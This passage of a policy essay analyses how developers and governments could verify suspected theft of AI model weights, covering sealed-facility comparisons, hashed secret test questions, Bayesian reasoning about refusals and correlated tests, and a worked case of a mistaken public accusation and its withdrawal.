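Comparing weights directly would be more decisive, but neither developer wants the other to see its weights. A neutral examiner could take both sets of weights into a sealed facility, run a program that both developers had inspected, and release only the result. Baker and colleagues suggest that such a test should at first reveal only yes or no. More detail would make a puzzling result easier to understand, but even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some training data.

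In Cankaya's design, each side brings its own computer and checks the other's output, and nothing leaves the facility unless the two agree. This avoids the need for a computer that both sides trust. By his account, researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build such electronics and have succeeded only with very simple chips. One side could still rig its machine to leak a little information by failing on purpose, so he proposes a limit on the number of faults before someone investigates.

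Cankaya's paper is a draft in which Cankaya invites readers to find mistakes, and Baker and colleagues say much of the technology they describe still has to be built or tested under attack. Researchers have shown they can compare weights when they have both files, but nobody appears to have shown that two hostile states can do it without exposing their models.

The examiner also has to know that it has the right file, because a thief could submit an innocent model and keep using the stolen one. If the suspect sells access to its model, the examiner can send the same questions to that service and to the submitted model and compare the answers. For a secret military model, the examiner would have to rely on hashes recorded earlier or on monitoring of the data centre.

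The two sides should agree on the test and its threshold before either suspects the other, since an accuser that chooses afterwards can pick whichever test gives the result it wants. But a thief that knows the exact questions can train its model to avoid the telltale answers. The accuser could therefore deposit a hash of its secret questions in advance and give the questions only to the examiner. The examiner would first try them on models known to be innocent, to check that the accuser hadn't prepared questions every competent model fails.

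SIPRI argued that no state will knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory. If AI developers behave the same way, thieves will refuse voluntary examinations, which will mostly clear the innocent. But many innocent developers will also refuse if an examination could expose their secrets. If 90% of thieves and 50% of innocent developers would refuse, a thief is only 1.8 times as likely to refuse as an innocent developer. If a safer procedure cut the innocent refusal rate to 20% and thieves still refused at 90%, a thief would be 4.5 times as likely to refuse. Better protection for the suspect's secrets therefore makes a refusal stronger evidence of theft.

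### When two tests count as one

An accuser that can't compare weights may rely on several weaker tests instead. Suppose two tests each catch 80% of stolen models and flag 5% of innocent ones, and both flag the suspect. If their errors are unrelated, both tests will flag an innocent model only 0.25% of the time. The combined likelihood ratio is then 256, which raises a 5% prior probability of theft to 93%.

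But both tests might respond to the same innocent trait, such as training on web text full of another model's answers. Suppose 4% of innocent models have this trait and always fail both tests, and the remaining errors are unrelated. Each test still flags 5% of innocent models, so each looks as accurate as before.

| In 2,000 cases, 100 of them thefts | Unrelated errors | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
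| Stolen models that fail both tests | 64 | 64 |
| Innocent models that fail both tests | About 5 | About 76 |
| Probability of theft after failing both | 93% | 46% |

A single alarm also left the accuser 46% sure, so the second test added nothing. An accuser that treated the two tests as independent would make a public charge on evidence that justified only a private question.

The published error rates of the two tests can't show whether the tests tend to fail together, since the rates are the same in both columns. Someone has to run both tests on the same innocent models and count how often both fail. If nobody has done that, the accuser can at least ask whether one innocent fact would explain both results. Shared wrong answers and similar phrasing could both come from training data the models share. An intrusion trace and a match between weights are much less likely to have the same innocent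 explanation, because contaminated web text doesn't cause a large transfer out of a company's network.

Evidence from people can overlap too. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" ways of checking an agreement, three of which use whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. If the same disgruntled employee is the source for all three, they provide only one person's account.

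### One suspicion from beginning to end

Suppose a developer, Alder, notices in March that one of its servers has sent out an unusually large amount of data. It thinks there is a 5% chance that someone took its model's weights. That is just enough for the first step, so it changes its passwords, restricts access for all staff, saves its logs, and deposits a hash of its weights.

In June a foreign laboratory, Birch, starts selling access to a new model. Alder tests the model with secret questions, and the result is positive. The test has a likelihood ratio of 16, and Alder is now 46% sure of theft. A second test, which examines the model's phrasing, is also positive, but it could share a bias with the first, so Alder keeps its estimate at 46%. Alder privately asks Birch how it trained the model and asks it to keep its records. Birch replies that it trained the model itself.

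In July, investigators find that the renter of the server that received Alder's data had used a contractor that also works for Birch. They judge this finding five times as likely if Birch was involved as if it was not, which raises the estimated probability of Birch's involvement to 81%. Alder's government says nothing in public, but it calls a technical consultation under its no-theft pledge with Birch's government and asks for a neutral comparison of the weights.

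If Birch agrees, the result should change the estimate a lot. Suppose the comparison would detect a stolen model 95% of the time and wrongly match one that wasn't stolen 0.1% of the time. A negative result would reduce the probability of theft to about 17%. The two governments could then close the case, while Alder kept its tighter security and continued looking for whoever received its data.

If Birch refuses, and the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, the estimate rises to 88%, slightly below the threshold for a public charge of theft. But Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a procedural breach in itself. If the pledge requires examination, Alder's government can announce that Birch refused it. That charge is easy to prove and remains true even if Birch is innocent of theft.

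Suppose Birch agrees and the weights match. The government says publicly that Birch's model derives from Alder's and accuses Birch of using stolen weights. It imposes sanctions on Birch but does not accuse Birch's government, since nothing so far connects that government to the theft.

Two months later, Birch produces a contract and dated payment records showing that it bought the model from the contractor, which had claimed to have trained it. The examiner confirms that the documents are genuine and finds no sign that Birch knew where the weights came from. The model did derive from Alder's, but the charge against Birch was mistaken.

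There appears to be no established procedure for withdrawing such a charge, though the cases from earlier decades suggest what it should include. The office that accused Birch should withdraw the charge as publicly as it made it. It should say which part was wrong and which still stands, lift the sanctions, and notify the customers and allied governments that received its warnings about Birch. Birch would still have to stop using Alder's weights. The evidence against the contractor would then go through the same steps as evidence for any other suspicion.

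Governments dislike admitting mistakes. The United States never withdrew its charge about yellow rain, and in the test-ban dispute it only softened its wording. A pledge could make withdrawal easier by having sanctions expire after, say, 90 days unless the accuser presented its evidence to the examiner again. An official who had lost confidence in the case could then let the sanctions lapse without persuading colleagues to reverse them. The government would still owe Birch a public correction, because customers might go on avoiding a company they remembered as a thief.

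Some charges will be weakened but not disproved. If Birch's payment records had been incomplete, for example, the government might no longer be 90% sure that Birch knew about the theft but still have reason to suspect that Birch did. The government should then lift the sanctions and announce that the charge is unproven, without calling it false. When the United States closed the question of the Soviet silos in 1977, it accepted the Soviet explanation but said it would keep watching for activity that might justify reopening the case.
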